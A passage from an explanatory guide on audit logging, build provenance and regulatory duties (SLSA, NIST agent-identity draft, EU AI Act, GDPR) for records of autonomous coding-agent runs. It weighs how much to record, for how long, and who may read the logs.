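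The audit trail should show what kind of actor approved each change and whether anyone bypassed a rule. In Cursor's code-hosting service, Origin, approval events include the type of reviewer, and merge events list any failing rules that someone was allowed to skip.

### Build provenance under SLSA

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a specification for showing where a piece of software came from. Its central record, provenance, is a statement that identifies the finished file by its hash and describes the build platform, the source and the build settings. The build track has three levels above zero:

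- **Level 1:** Provenance exists, but someone could have forged it.
- **Level 2:** A hosted platform runs the build and signs the provenance.
- **Level 3:** The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps.

Level 3 is directly relevant to the attack Khan described at Cline because it requires that no build be able to plant false entries in a cache another build uses. Provenance could also have exposed the unauthorised release, which the attacker published with a token instead of through Cline's normal process. Users would have benefited only if their software had checked for valid provenance before installing the release.

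Provenance doesn't show whether the code is any good. If the 2 a.m. agent writes a flawed fix and a developer merges it, a Level 3 build produces valid provenance for the flawed program. The build record also omits the tickets and error reports that led to the change.

SLSA's newer source track covers the history of the code. Its highest level requires two trusted people to agree to each change on a protected branch, so a coding agent and a reviewing agent would not meet it by themselves. Companies can adopt SLSA voluntarily, but it becomes binding if a customer contract requires a particular level.

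### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering how existing identity standards should apply to agents. In February, it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). One aim is to make an agent's action traceable to the agent's own identity and then to the person who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The proposal would build on standards such as OAuth and OpenID Connect instead of inventing new ones.

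This aim closely matches what the 2 a.m. run needs. Its log should identify both Mara and the agent, so that readers can see the agent's part and tell who gave it its authority.

NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* imposes no requirements. It describes a potential project and asks for feedback on whether the project would be feasible and useful, so a vendor can't truthfully claim to comply with a NIST standard for agent identity on the basis of this paper. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and that one of its authors is due to present the next steps on 10 November 2026. If a standard follows, a team that already records both the agent and the delegating person will probably have little to change.

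### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets detailed logging duties, but only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk.

- **Article 12** requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events over its lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system is in use.
- **Article 19** requires the provider, which is broadly the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep the automatic logs under its control.
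- **Article 26** places a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its authority, along with duties on human oversight and monitoring.

Providers and deployers must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is at least 181 days, so GitHub's 180-day view would fall just short.

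#### Whether a coding pipeline is high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. It can also be high-risk if it is intended for use in an area listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, access to essential services or critical infrastructure. Writing and testing software is not on that list, so these logging duties would not normally apply to the 2 a.m. run.

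A pipeline is more likely to count as high-risk if it makes decisions about people. Annex III covers systems intended to allocate work based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. Anthropic suggests a scheduled task that assigns issues to developers by area of code, which doesn't appear to depend on personal traits. A system that assigned bugs based on how quickly each developer had worked in the past could well be high-risk.

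If a company makes a high-risk system for screening job applicants, that system must meet Article 12, but the agent that fixes its bugs doesn't become high-risk for that reason alone. The company may still need records of the agent's changes for the product's technical documentation and quality management.

#### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the areas in Annex III, and a year later for systems linked to regulated products. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved these dates to **2 December 2027** and **2 August 2028**. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). As of 7 October 2026, Articles 12, 19 and 26 therefore impose no logging duties on either group.

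The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to companies within its scope. It covers customers' details in error reports and records of what employees did. A company must have a legal basis for keeping this data, keep only what it needs, protect it, and delete it once the purpose for keeping it ends.

The GDPR also gives the company a reason to keep good records. If the agent publishes personal data, the company generally has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A list of what the agent read and posted lets the company establish whose data was involved, when it might otherwise have to assume that the agent exposed everything it could reach.

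### Legal duties, contracts and good practice

| Source | Status for the 2 a.m. run | What it means for the records |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A legal duty if the company is in scope and the records contain personal data | Limit, protect and eventually delete them, and document breaches |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | A future legal duty for high-risk systems, which probably don't include this run | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
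| SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | Usually a contractual commitment | Evidence that the company follows its own controls |
| SLSA | Good practice, unless a contract requires a level | Signed provenance for releases |
| NIST's concept paper | A draft for discussion | Nothing yet |
| OpenTelemetry's agent conventions | An unfinished technical convention | Common field names |

A company may have other duties because of its industry or country, such as banking rules. Customers and auditors can also hold it to the promises in its own security policy, even those no law required.

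### How much to record

The best argument for recording everything is that nobody knows beforehand which detail will matter. In the Slack example, metadata would have shown that the agent ran a command and that it succeeded. Only the command's text and the output the model received revealed the cause.

Storage cost is a weak reason not to keep full logs of one nightly run. Each request to the model repeats the conversation so far, so the logs grow quickly. If a run makes 30 requests and each adds 4,000 tokens, the full requests contain 4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 1.86 million tokens. At four bytes per token, that is about 7.4 MB per run, or 2.7 GB a year. Saving only what each request adds reduces this to less than 0.2 GB a year. The cost becomes significant for a company with thousands of runs a day, especially if its monitoring service charges by volume.

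A stronger objection to a complete archive is that it puts private code, customers' details and any leaked credentials in one place, so a thief could get them all with one break-in. The archive also gives managers a detailed record of what employees asked agents to do. People may then avoid asking the agent honest questions, or move their work to a personal account that the company can't audit.

Keeping metadata longer than content gets most of the benefit with less risk. For the 2 a.m. run, the company could keep the run number, versions, identities, actions, approvals and hashes for 18 months, which covers a year-long audit period and the time to complete the audit. It could keep the full conversation and tool results, encrypted and in a separate store, for 90 days, which would have covered the 58 days in the Cline case. If someone reports an incident, the company can keep the relevant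 runs longer.

Two named people should be able to open the full records, and the company should log each time they do. The agent should have no access to the store.
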